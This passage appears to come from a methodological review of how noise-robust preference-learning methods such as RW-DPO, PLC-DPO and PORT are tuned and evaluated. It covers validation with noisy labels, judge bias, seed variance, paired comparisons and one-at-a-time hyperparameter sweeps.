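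Their results show how much the choice of the cut c, RW-DPO's threshold for reducing a pair's weight, can matter. With 10% random flips and c fixed at 0.85, the value they used for the language model, RW-DPO had a relative error of 0.409, worse than DPO's 0.364. When they used clean validation labels to choose c from 0.85, 1 and 1.25, the error fell to 0.219. With 30% flips, the choice mattered much less. RW-DPO's error was 0.497 with the fixed cut and 0.465 with the chosen one, against 0.728 for DPO.

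Noisy validation labels would also be a poor guide in the simulations with random flips. DPO estimated the direction of the preference about as well as the robust methods, with an angle error of 0.383 compared with their range of 0.374 to 0.391. The robust methods mainly corrected the size of the margins. Accuracy doesn't depend on that size, so it would barely distinguish the methods, and noisy log-loss would be lowest for margins that are too small. Luo and colleagues don't report a version of these simulations tuned on noisy labels, so we don't know how large the gain would be without clean ones.

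For the language model, they chose c on a single development cell, the combination of flip rate ρ = 0.2 and seed 0. The win rates here are against DPO trained for one epoch.

| Cut c | Validation log-loss | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.773 | 69.7 |
| 0.85 | 0.615 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 0.619 | 72.8 |
| 1.25 | 0.617 | 72.8 |

The candidates were 0.85, 1 and 1.25, and Luo and colleagues ran 1.25 only after the main experiments, to complete the comparison. The results in this cell are decent evidence against c = 0.5, but they don't distinguish between the other three values. Those three log-losses differ by at most 0.004, and a 0.1-point difference in win rate is 2 prompts out of 2,000. On the test set, which played no part in the choice, c = 1.25 had a lower log-loss than c = 0.85 (0.644 against 0.660).

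Luo and colleagues don't say whether the validation labels in this cell were clean. For the language-model runs they write only "validation log-loss", and the set they call clean is the test set. The results are weak evidence that the validation labels were clean too, because flips normally raise the log-loss of a model that has learned something, yet at c = 0.85 the validation log-loss was lower than the test log-loss. But the two sets contain different pairs, which could also explain the gap. A paper that selects settings this way should state whether the validation labels were flipped, so that readers know whether they can repeat the procedure on their own data.

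### Preference accuracy and the quality of answers

Even with clean labels, accuracy may not rank the models by what the user cares about. The table gives accuracy on the clean test set and the win rate against DPO trained on unflipped labels, both after two epochs and averaged over flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%.

| Method | Preference accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 66.2 | 36.8 |
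| DPO | 65.2 | 40.7 |
| rDPO | 64.6 | 45.3 |
| RW-DPO | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| PLC-DPO | 62.4 | 54.0 |

The two orders are exactly reversed, apart from the near-tie at the bottom. Choosing the method with the best accuracy would select cDPO, whose answers the judge rated worst. Accuracy and win rate also moved in opposite directions within RW-DPO. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30%, its accuracy fell from 64.3 to 61.2% while its win rate rose from 53.4 to 55.1%.

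Added label noise can't explain this, since nobody flipped the test labels, though they still contain UltraFeedback's original errors. A plausible reason is that the two scores measure different abilities. Accuracy depends on which of two existing responses the model has made relatively more likely, while the win rate depends on what the model writes itself. cDPO holds margins down, so it may order pairs well without changing the model's own answers much. The judge, a reward model, may also give RW-DPO and PLC-DPO answers higher scores for some feature that people would not prefer.

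Log-loss has the same problem. At c = 0.5, the model's validation log-loss was 0.773, worse than the 0.693 a model gets by always predicting 50%, yet it beat one-epoch DPO on about 70% of prompts. Accuracy is a sensible target for a reward model, which compares given responses. For a language model that writes answers, an experimenter should first check on a few configurations that accuracy or log-loss agrees with the win rate before using it to choose among many.

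### Clean labels, repeated labels, judges and fixed recipes

When 30% of validation labels are flipped at random, 320 clean pairs rank models as well as 2,000 noisy ones. Clean pairs also protect against patterned errors, provided that the people who check them don't share the original annotators' bias. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), most of the classification methods did better when tuned on clean validation labels, although the study's main findings stayed the same. Even with clean pairs, the score is still accuracy or log-loss, with all the problems shown in the last table.

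Repeated annotation gives an estimate of the flip rate. If two annotators err independently at rate ρ, they disagree on 2ρ(1 − ρ) of the pairs, so 42% disagreement implies ρ = 0.3. For ranking, however, labelling new pairs is more efficient if unlabelled pairs are plentiful. A majority vote of three annotators with ρ = 0.3 is still wrong 21.6% of the time, so the example that needed 12,500 single labels would need about 6,200 pairs with three labels each, or 18,600 labels. Neither option removes a bias that all the annotators share.

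The best evidence that noisy labels can guide a hyperparameter search comes from crowdsourced classification, where several workers may label the same item. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, tested 13 methods on 35 variants of five datasets, with 50 configurations per method. They chose configurations using clean labels, using several scores based on noisy labels, or by taking the defaults. Choosing by noisy scores came fairly close to choosing with clean labels, and averaging each configuration's ranks across the noisy scores worked well. Default settings did consistently badly. The selection rule also changed the order of the methods. On one news dataset, the method that came first with default settings was fifth after tuning on clean labels, and another rose from ninth to first.

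These results are encouraging, but they come from small classifiers, for which accuracy was the actual goal. Herde and colleagues also cite experiments showing that systematic errors can still mislead validation. One remedy they mention, from 2017, flips additional training labels according to an estimated pattern of the errors and leaves the validation labels unchanged. A model that fits the pattern then does worse in validation.

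A reward-model judge scores the model's own answers, and it needs prompts but no preference labels. Most of the compute goes to generating answers for every configuration. The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it gives long answers higher scores, the example of J and L applies to it too.

The remaining option is to fix a recipe and skip validation. Cho and colleagues defined three presets for PLC-DPO (conservative, balanced and aggressive) and used the aggressive one for all their main results. This prevents them from picking the best preset for each benchmark, but they justify the choice by comparing the three presets on the same evaluation sets. A fixed recipe is fully independent of the test only if its values come from other data. It may also fit one noise level better than another. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found that as random label flips increased,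 cross-validation on the noisy labels chose ensembles with fewer decision trees.

### Tuning and reporting with the same judge

Once a judge has chosen the settings, its score for the winner is too high on average, for two reasons.

Luck can inflate the winning configuration's score. Suppose 24 configurations are equally good and the experimenter compares each with the same opponent on 2,000 prompts. Each win rate then has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring configuration will on average score about 2.2 points above its true value. Scoring it again on new prompts removes this excess.

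The other problem is bias, which new prompts don't fix. Suppose configuration P has a true win rate of 54%, while Q has a true win rate of 52% but gives longer answers, for which the judge adds 4 points. The search picks Q and reports 56%, and Q will score about 56% on any other set of prompts with the same judge. A wider search has more chances to find a configuration that the judge overrates. A baseline that the experimenter didn't tune doesn't benefit from this selection, so the measured gain over it is inflated too.

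Scoring with a second judge can reveal the problem. When Cho and colleagues rescored the same answers to the 80 Vicuna prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of their reward model, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO fell from 76.9 to 61.3, and ROPO's fell from 71.9 to 55.0. PLC-DPO stayed ahead, which supports the direction of the gain, but its size clearly depends on the judge, since PLC-DPO's lead over an even score of 50 shrank from 27 points to 11. Tuning on the first judge probably explains little of this drop, because the choice was only between three presets. Claude may have called more ties, which pull every score toward 50.

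A reasonable procedure is to split the prompts, tune on the first part with one judge, and report results on the second part with a different judge. The two judges should not come from the same model family or be trained on the same data, because they may then share biases. Luo and colleagues avoided part of the problem by choosing c with log-loss instead of the judge that produced their final win rates.

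It also helps to report how far the selected score falls below the best available. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) gives three test accuracies for each method: the best at any epoch, the average over the last few epochs, and the accuracy at the epoch selected using noisy validation labels. An experimenter comparing hyperparameter settings can likewise report the final score of the configuration selected by validation next to the best score in the sweep. In the RW-DPO development cell, selecting by log-loss gave a configuration with a win rate of 72.7, while the best available was 72.8.

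## Measuring how much results vary by chance

Two training runs with identical settings get different scores if their random seeds differ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested this on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that they were training to reason in Greek. Three seeds of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than all the differences between training sets and recipes that they had spent weeks interpreting. By their count, five of their conclusions no longer held. A sensitivity analysis is more prone to this problem than most experiments, because it compares many configurations and often has only one run of each.

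### Where the variation comes from

The training seed usually sets the starting values of any new weights, such as adapters, and the order in which training visits the data. Changing either one alone produces nearly as much variation as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models from scratch, five per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss (the typical distance of a run from the average) was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Apparently a small disturbance is enough to change the course of a run, so holding the data order fixed, as Luo and colleagues did, probably removes little of the variation.

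The size of the variation depends on the data. *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, with ten seeds on each dataset. Its accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points on one dataset, and 51.0% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points on another. The variation can also be lopsided. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. This looks more like an occasional breakdown than ordinary scatter. An average and a standard deviation describe such results badly, so listing every run is better.

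When experimenters flip labels at random, the choice of which pairs to flip adds another source of chance. With 20,000 pairs and a flip probability of ρ = 0.2, the realized flip rate will almost always be within 0.6 percentage points of 20%, but only about a fifth of the pairs flipped in one random draw will also be flipped in another. Cho and colleagues make one draw per flip rate and train every method on it. This is fair to the methods, but the results may still depend on which pairs were flipped, and varying only the training seed can't show whether they do. It is safer to make a new draw for each seed and train every method on that same draw.

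The prompts are a sample too, and not always a random one. For AlpacaEval with a commercial judge, Cho and colleagues took the first 200 prompts by ID. Scores also vary more by chance if the model samples its answers instead of always choosing the most probable token. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times each, changing only the seed, and sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one run had a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another had 0.82.

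A reward model used as a judge normally gives an answer the same score every time. A chat model may not, and its verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so Cho and colleagues randomized the order when Claude was the judge. Judging the same answers twice and counting the changed verdicts measures this variation and takes little compute.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021), the standard study of these sources, varied them separately on five tasks, with 200 runs for each source in training. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally contributed less than half as much, about the same as the data order. Repeating the whole hyperparameter search with different random choices contributed, on average, about as much as the starting weights. The models were small by today's standards, but the newer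 results give no reason to think the problem has gone away. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are still rare for large models because fine-tuning is expensive.

### The error from a limited number of prompts

If a model wins a share p of n randomly chosen prompts, the standard error of its win rate, in points, is

standard error = 100 · √( p(1 − p)/n ) ≤ 50/√n

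The standard error of a win rate is at most 5.6 points for the 80 Vicuna prompts, 3.5 for a subset of 200, 1.8 for the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 1.1 for the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. It is this large only when the win rate is 50% and there are no ties. At a win rate of 77% on Vicuna, it is 4.7 points. If a fifth of the verdicts are ties, the standard error near 50% falls by about a tenth. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, or 11 points for a Vicuna win rate near 50%.

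When two configurations face the same opponent on separate sets of 2,000 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 1.6 points. Using the same 2,000 prompts for both usually makes the error smaller, because both configurations tend to win on the prompts that the opponent answers badly. As with validation pairs, only the prompts on which their results differ affect the difference. If these are a share D of the n prompts, and ties are rare, the standard error of a small difference is about 100 · √(D/n) points. Unrelated results at win rates near 50% would give D = 50% and an error of 1.6 points again. The error is 1.0 point at D = 20% and 0.5 points at D = 5%.

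Experimenters should therefore use the same prompts for the whole sweep and store the verdict on every prompt, because a reader cannot calculate D from the final win rates alone. But sharing prompts does not reduce variation between training runs.

### Three seeds of PLC-DPO

Cho and colleagues trained three methods with seeds 42, 43 and 44 on UltraFeedback without added flips, and compared every run with the DPO model from seed 42. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the seeds.

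| | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 2,000 | 80 |
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

The paper doesn't name the model used for the three seeds, but it is probably Qwen2.5-7B, which the preceding comparison uses. However, the main Qwen2.5-7B run of PLC-DPO cannot be one of the three. No number in a set of three can lie more than 1.15 standard deviations from the set's average, and the main run's scores of 58.8 on UltraFeedback and 76.9 on Vicuna are 2.5 and 1.5 standard deviations above the averages here. The mean over the three benchmarks is 65.7 for the main run and 60.2 for the three seeds. The default recipe appears a third time, with a score of 58.3, as the reference point for a sweep of PLC-DPO's settings. If these all used the same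 model and recipe, their scores vary by more than 7 points with no deliberate change of settings.

That sweep uses the three-benchmark mean as its score, so the deviation of the mean is the one to know. If the benchmarks vary independently, it is

√(1.5² + 1.6² + 7.0²)/3 = 2.4 points

and if they rise and fall together, it is (1.5 + 1.6 + 7.0)/3 = 3.4 points. The difference between two single runs of the same configuration then has a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.8 points. Most of this comes from Vicuna, which has the fewest prompts but the same weight as the others. In the independent case it supplies 91% of the variance, and without it the deviation of the mean would be 1.1.

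Some of the variation between seeds would occur even if every seed produced an equally good model, because each retrained model writes new answers and on many prompts the verdict could go either way. On Vicuna's 80 prompts, this alone could give PLC-DPO's score a standard deviation of up to 5.3 points, compared with up to 1.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 on UltraFeedback. The observed standard deviations, 7.0, 1.5 and 1.6 respectively, are not clearly larger. The Vicuna result is therefore weak evidence of unstable training, but it does suggest that 80 prompts are too few.

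All of these deviations are rough estimates, because three runs give very little information about spread. The table gives the 95% interval for the true deviation as a multiple of the estimate, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Number of seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

PLC-DPO's reported standard deviation of 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.8 to 9.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same calculation for their own standard deviation of 4.4 points and got an interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

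Luo and colleagues report 18 standard deviations for their two-epoch language models, each from three seeds, covering every combination of method and flip rate. These range from 0.2 to 2.9 points, but samples of three would produce much of that range by chance. If the true standard deviation is the same for every combination, it can be estimated by averaging the squares of all 18 and taking the square root, which gives 1.2 points, with an interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6. The 0.2 for RW-DPO without flips is then mostly luck and too low to serve as an error bar.

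In a hyperparameter sweep, the experimenter can repeat the default configuration about ten times and use the standard deviation of those runs as an estimate for configurations run only once. Settings close to the point where training breaks down may vary more, so it also helps to repeat a few runs at the ends of the range.

To decide how many seeds a comparison needs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the usual formula for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, when single runs have standard deviation s:

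seeds per configuration = 2 · ( (1.96 + 1.28) · s/Δ )²

With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per configuration, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. They did not have the resources to run either number. With the pooled standard deviation of 1.2 points from Luo and colleagues' runs, detecting a difference of 3 points would take four seeds, and detecting one of 2 points would take about eight. Few experimenters can run this many seeds for every point in a sweep, but many could for the two or three comparisons that the conclusion depends on.

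### A single baseline run as the opponent

DPO models that differ only in their seed should average about 50 against each other, but the DPO row of the seed table shows averages of 47.6, 46.9 and 41.3 against the seed-42 run. These averages probably include that run's comparison with itself, which is exactly 50. If so, the other two seeds averaged about 46, 45 and 37. Seed 42 seems to have been a good run for DPO on these prompts.

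Every win rate in the table depends partly on how lucky the DPO run used as the opponent was, and here that luck worked against the new methods. PLC-DPO beats an even score of 50 by 9.4, 4.8 and 16.3 points, but it beats DPO's average score against the same opponent by 11.8, 7.9 and 25.0 points. If the opponent had been an unlucky DPO run, the error would have favoured PLC-DPO, and a reader who saw only PLC-DPO's win rates could not have detected it.

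Testing more configurations does not average this error away. Suppose 24 configurations each have one run, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and all are compared with the same DPO model. DPO's three-benchmark mean has a standard deviation of about 2.9, by the same calculation as for PLC-DPO. Averaging over the 24 configurations cuts the error from their own runs to 0.5 points, but the 2.9 from the DPO model remains. Finding that all 24 beat DPO is therefore much weaker evidence than 24 separate confirmations, since one weak DPO run could lift them all above 50. The order of the configurations is more reliable, because chance variation in the DPO model affects them all in much the same way.

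Luo and colleagues reduced the shared error by averaging each win rate over three DPO opponents. Their DPO runs without flips had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a shared error of about 0.6 points remains. Another solution is to train DPO with as many seeds as the new method, score all the runs against one fixed outside model, and subtract one method's average score from the other's.

### Comparing runs in pairs

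If two methods train on the same preference pairs with the same flipped labels and the same seed, their scores share some random variation, which cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. The average of these differences, one per pair of runs, is the estimated gain. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs of runs.

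Luo and colleagues' simulations show how much it can help to compare methods on the same datasets. They compared RW-DPO with a likelihood that Copas proposed in 1988, which corrects every label for one assumed flip rate and has the same form as UDPO. Under random flips, the average relative error (the distance between the estimated and true coefficients, divided by the size of the true ones) was 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.385 for Copas. Each average had a standard error of up to 0.005, so noise could easily have hidden the gap if the methods had run on separate simulated datasets. But both ran on the same 4,800 datasets, and the paired differences averaged 0.0039 in RW-DPO's favor, with a standard error of 0.0008. This average is 4.9 standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

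The difference is still only 1% of the error, and its sign depends on the flip rate. RW-DPO had a higher error than Copas at 10% flips (0.227 against 0.212) and a lower error at 40% (0.612 against 0.634). RW-DPO has the lower average error over this mix of flip rates, but a mix with more low rates could reverse that.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a test that guards against accepting gains that are statistically clear but small. They estimate the probability that method A beats method B in a paired run and look for about 75%, with a confidence interval that excludes 50%. RW-DPO would fall far short of 75% against Copas. The standard error of 0.0008 implies that single differences have a standard deviation of about 0.055, so if they are roughly normal, RW-DPO wins on about 53% of datasets. In Bouthillier and colleagues' simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of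 the meaningful improvements and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. With 50 paired runs, their test missed about 30% and gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

Pairing may help less for language models. Two methods with different losses start to diverge at the first update, so their runs may have little in common by the end even if they share a seed. Using the same flipped labels for both methods probably matters more. The paired standard error will show whether pairing cancelled any of the variation between runs, but with only three pairs, the average difference has to exceed 4.3 standard errors, instead of the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

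Cho and colleagues don't report scores for individual seeds, so readers can't pair the runs. Without pairing, PLC-DPO leads ROPO by 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 (standard error 1.0), trails it by 1.0 on UltraFeedback (standard error 1.0) and leads by 7.8 on Vicuna (standard error 4.3). These differences don't show which method is better. The evidence that PLC-DPO beats DPO is much stronger, because its lead over the average DPO run is four to seven standard errors on each benchmark.

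### Picking the best of many runs

When 24 equally good configurations are tested on 2,000 prompts, prompt sampling alone makes the best score about 2.2 points too high, and variation between training runs adds to this. If the configurations' three-benchmark means have a standard deviation of 2.4 to 3.4 points, the excess averages 5 to 7 points. The excess grows slowly with the size of the search, from 0.8 standard deviations for the best of 3 runs to 1.5 for the best of 10, 1.9 for 24 and 2.5 for 100.

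Real differences between configurations reduce the amount by which the best score in a sweep overstates that configuration's true performance, but they don't eliminate it. If true scores and random errors are both normally distributed and vary equally across the sweep, about half of the best configuration's lead over the average will disappear when someone reruns it.

Testing the winning run on new prompts corrects only part of its inflated score. If the run happened to produce an unusually good model, that model will do well on new prompts too. This is fine for someone who wants to release the model, but recommending the settings requires knowing what another user will get from a new training run, and only fresh seeds can show that. The new average should exclude the winning run. If that run scored 5 points too high, averaging it with two fresh runs would still leave the result about 1.7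 points too high.

Tuning on one seed can also introduce an error that later repeats cannot remove. The chosen values may suit that seed's data order or flips better than most others, and every repeat uses those values. Bouthillier and colleagues compared such repeats with full repeats of the entire procedure, including the hyperparameter search. When they varied only the starting weights, any number of repeats gave an estimate no more accurate than about two full ones. When they also varied the data split and the other random choices in training, 100 repeats were as accurate as between 2 and 100 full ones, depending on the task. The 100 repeats took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for 100 full ones.

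An experimenter who can do only a few extra runs should use them to repeat the winning configuration, the default configuration and DPO. Each round of repeats should use a new seed and a new random draw of flipped preference labels, with the same draw for all three.

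## Varying one setting at a time

In the usual sensitivity analysis, the experimenter changes one setting, retrains the model, puts the setting back and moves on to the next. This is the easiest kind to run and to read, but it is easy to conclude too much from it.

### The procedure

1. Write down the default configuration, which should be the one whose gain the paper advertises. Train it and DPO with several seeds.
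2. Change one setting to the first value in its range and leave all the others at their defaults. Retrain from the same starting model, on the same pairs with the same flipped labels.
3. If DPO has this setting too, retrain DPO at the same value.
4. Score every run on the same prompts with the same judge.
5. After the last value, return the setting to its default and start on the next one.
6. Report every score next to DPO's score at the same value.

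Step 5 distinguishes a sensitivity analysis from tuning. If an experimenter keeps the best value found so far instead of restoring the default, the results will depend on the order in which the settings are varied, and the later lines will no longer pass through the advertised configuration.

Step 3 matters only for settings that DPO and PLC-DPO share. DPO has no tie temperature, so varying it in PLC-DPO cannot change DPO's score. Skipping step 3 for the tie temperature saves compute, which is best used to run DPO with more seeds.

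The number of runs grows slowly as settings are added. Testing four new values for each of six settings takes 24 runs plus the default. Cho and colleagues needed about 8 hours on two GPUs to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model with adapters, so 25 such runs would take about 200 hours, or just over eight days, not counting the time to generate and judge answers. Training every combination of the same values would take 5⁶ = 15,625 runs, or about 14 years on the same two GPUs.

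Some settings are hard to change alone. With a fixed number of epochs, halving the batch size doubles the number of weight updates. The experimenter has to decide whether to hold epochs or updates constant, and should report the choice.

### The sweep of PLC-DPO

Cho and colleagues swept six settings of PLC-DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on UltraFeedback without added flips. The score is the mean win rate against DPO on the UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 and Vicuna prompts.

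| Setting | Default | Win rate at each value tried | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction temperature τ_dir | 0.55 | 60.1 at 0.35; 55.7 at 0.75; 52.9 at 1.0; 56.5 at 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Tie temperature τ_tie | 1.15 | 60.6 at 0.85; 59.1 at 1.0; 60.9 at 1.3; 62.9 at 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Confidence exponent κ | 0.8 | 60.3 at 0.5; 58.2 at 1.0; 60.3 at 1.5; 60.8 at 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Maximum correction γ_max | 0.85 | 55.0 at 0.25; 55.5 at 0.5; 55.3 at 0.7; 62.4 at 0.95 | 7.4 |
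| Warm-up, share of training | 0.07 | 57.9 at 0; 61.6 at 0.03; 64.4 at 0.15; 59.1 at 0.30 | 6.5 |
| Decay of running averages α | 0.98 | 58.7 at 0.90; 61.8 at 0.95; 61.9 at 0.99; 60.2 at 0.995 | 3.2 |

The default configuration, which is the fifth point on every line, scored 58.3. The other 24 configurations all scored above 50, with a mean of 59.3. Cho and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not depend on a single favourable setting, and that changing τ_dir and γ_max affects the score most.

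The first conclusion holds up fairly well for this score. The lowest win rate was 52.9, at τ_dir = 1.0. That is only 1.2 standard deviations above 50 if single runs have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, the lower of the two estimates from the three seeds. But the runs at the neighbouring values, 0.75 and 1.5, also scored above 50, and the average across all three values is 55.0, with a standard error of 1.4. All the runs probably face the same DPO model, though, in which case the 24 wins are not independent.

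The mean can also hide losses on individual benchmarks. A configuration scoring 70 on Vicuna and 47 on the other two would average 54.7 and count as a win. The sweep covers three of the seven benchmarks in the main comparison, and PLC-DPO did better on these three (65.7 on average) than on the other four (61.5). With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B model, it lost to DPO on two of those four, scoring 42.5 on MT-Bench and 45.8 on HH-RLHF. A sweep scored on all seven might include some losses.

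### Are the six ranges larger than chance?

If one configuration were trained four times with different seeds, the highest and lowest scores would differ by 2.06 standard deviations on average, and by more than 3.63 only 5% of the time. The standard deviation across seeds is 2.45 points (2.4 after rounding), so these figures are about 5.0 and 8.9 points. The six ranges in the table average 5.1 points, and none exceeds 8.9.

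The largest range, 7.4 points, is also weaker evidence that the setting matters because it is the largest of six. If none of the settings had any effect, at least one of the six ranges would still reach 7.4 points about 60% of the time. The standard deviation of all 24 scores is 2.9 points, between the two estimates for a single configuration under different seeds (2.4 and 3.4).

The sweep is stronger evidence that the gain stays positive when one setting changes at a time than that some settings matter more than others. It also doesn't show that the settings have no effect, because the seed deviation comes from only three runs and the true value could be half as large. The ranges for τ_dir, γ_max and the warm-up would then all be too large to attribute to chance.

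The warm-up scores illustrate the problem. From the shortest warm-up to the longest, with the default included, they are 57.9, 61.6, 58.3, 64.4 and 59.1. There is no obvious reason why a longer warm-up would help, hurt, help and hurt again. The differences at the short end are especially suspicious because PLC-DPO makes very little correction early in training. Cho and colleagues found that the first 20% of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction weight. Extending the warm-up from nothing to 3% of training should therefore barely change the updates, yet the two scores differ by 3.7 points.

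A range also doesn't show how scores change along a line, which is more informative here. The 16 runs on the lines for τ_tie, κ, the warm-up and α average 60.5, close to the average of 60.2 for the three seeds of the default. The average is 55.3 for the three runs with γ_max below its default and 55.0 for the three with τ_dir above its default. Both averages are about 5 points lower, and each has a standard error of about 1.4. I would treat this pattern as a lead rather than a result, since nobody predicted it before seeing the scores, but it does fit how the method works.

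For a pair with standardized margin z, PLC-DPO gives its three verdicts weights in proportion to

clean: exp(z/τ_dir)  flipped: exp(−z/τ_dir)  tie: exp(−|z|/τ_tie)

each multiplied by a fixed starting weight. If q is the largest of the three weights after they have been scaled to sum to one, the share of the loss that comes from the corrected version is

w = γ_max · ( (q − 1/3)/(2/3) )^κ

and the remaining share, 1 − w, is ordinary DPO.

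A pair whose margin is one standard deviation below the running average has z = −1. If its starting weights are equal, the default settings give the flipped verdict a weight of 0.91 and set w to 0.76, so the reversed DPO loss makes up 70% of the pair's loss. Raising τ_dir to 1.5 cuts this to 34%, and lowering γ_max to 0.25 cuts it to 20%. Either change makes the pair train mostly in the direction of its label. Both changes make PLC-DPO more like DPO, so each should bring the win rate closer to 50.

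An experimenter would need about five seeds per configuration to confirm a difference of 5 points, according to the formula Kirouane and Petrocheilos used. Running three configurations (the default, τ_dir = 1.0, and γ_max = 0.25) five times each would take 15 runs, fewer than the original sweep.

### The configuration at the centre

A sweep tests the reported gain only if it varies each setting around the configuration that produced the gain. The main run of PLC-DPO on the same model averaged 65.7 on these three benchmarks, while the sweep's default configuration scored 58.3. The 7.4-point gap is as large as the largest range in the table.

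The variations appear to start from the aggressive preset, which the main results also use. None of its six values is among those tried, as expected if it is the starting point. The tried values do include all six from the conservative preset, but if that were the starting point, six entries in the table would repeat a single configuration, with scores ranging from 52.9 to 64.4.

Cho and colleagues do not explain the gap, and they don't mention it in their appendix on the presets or their description of the training setup. A different seed, a different DPO model as the opponent, or a change in hardware or software could have contributed.

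All 24 scores in the sweep are 1.3 to 12.8 points below the 65.7 that the default scored in the main run. The default's true average on these benchmarks seems more likely to be about 60, and the main run was either lucky or done under different conditions. If the true average were 65.7, changing any of the six settings in either direction would have lowered the score, so the default would have to be close to the best value for all six at once. If the average is about 60, the sweep supports a gain of about 10 points over parity, and a user should not expect the extra 5 or 6 points in the main comparison.

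If the experimenter plots the reported score next to the scores from repeated runs of the default settings, readers can see whether it is typical of those settings.

### Settings that the sweep left fixed

All six settings are specific to PLC-DPO. For both DPO and PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁵, β at 0.01, the adapter rank at 16 and the batch size at 64, and trained for one epoch. The sweep therefore can't show whether DPO would match PLC-DPO if these shared settings were tuned.

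The starting weights of PLC-DPO's three verdicts and the lower limit on its running standard deviation also stayed fixed. Cho and colleagues treat both constants as implementation details and leave them out of the table of presets. The starting weights could matter because they influence how many pairs near zero the method treats as ties.

Setting a hyperparameter to zero in one of these sweeps is not always equivalent to an ablation. With no warm-up, PLC-DPO scored 57.9 in the sweep but only 48.9 in the ablation. The ablation used a smaller model and slightly different benchmarks, but it also removed the confidence gate, which the sweep kept. The gate may provide most of the warm-up's benefit when there is no warm-up.

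### A batch-size sweep without a baseline

Batch size is a shared setting, but some noise-robust methods also use the batch to set how much weight the data gets. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives each token position its own weight in the DPO loss. It ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in the current batch and gives less weight to positions where the rejected token ranks higher than the chosen one. With only one pair in the batch, the ranking is based on very few tokens.

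Zhu and colleagues varied the batch size for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They had GPT-4 compare the model's answers before and after preference learning on 100 safety prompts.

| Pairs per batch | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 42.8 |
| 16 (default) | 44.3 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a few pairs are enough and that PORT does not need large batches. The order of the three scores fits that conclusion, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4 judged every comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped, and they dropped ties and inconsistent verdicts, so each win rate comes from at most 100 prompts. Each win rate therefore has a standard error of about 5 points or more, while the drop from 16 pairs to one is 5.2 points.

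It is also unclear whether the small batch reduces any gain over DPO, because there is no DPO score for this model at any batch size. All three win rates are below 50, so on these prompts each trained model did worse than the model it started from. DPO might lose just as much at a batch size of one, where an epoch has 16 times as many updates and each update is based on a single label that may be wrong.

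A better test would separate the batch's two roles, ranking tokens and updating the model. It could rank tokens over 1, 4 or 16 pairs but always use 16 pairs per update. Any drop in performance would then come from the ranking or from chance. A second sweep would vary the number of pairs per update for both PORT and DPO. The same applies to PLC-DPO, which updates its running averages from each batch. Nobody has swept its batch size.

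### Sweeps of a reward model

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) swept shared settings over wider ranges in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains a small network on a frozen language model's internal representations to score single responses. The labels mark each response as good or bad, and the experimenters flipped some of them.

Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. SelectiveRM uses this to match the labels in a batch with the model's predictions. The distance is larger if the two responses have different representations, or if the label disagrees with the prediction. A setting called the mass quota fixes the share of the data that has to be matched. The method leaves out the rest, where the distances are largest, and this part should contain many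 of the wrong labels.

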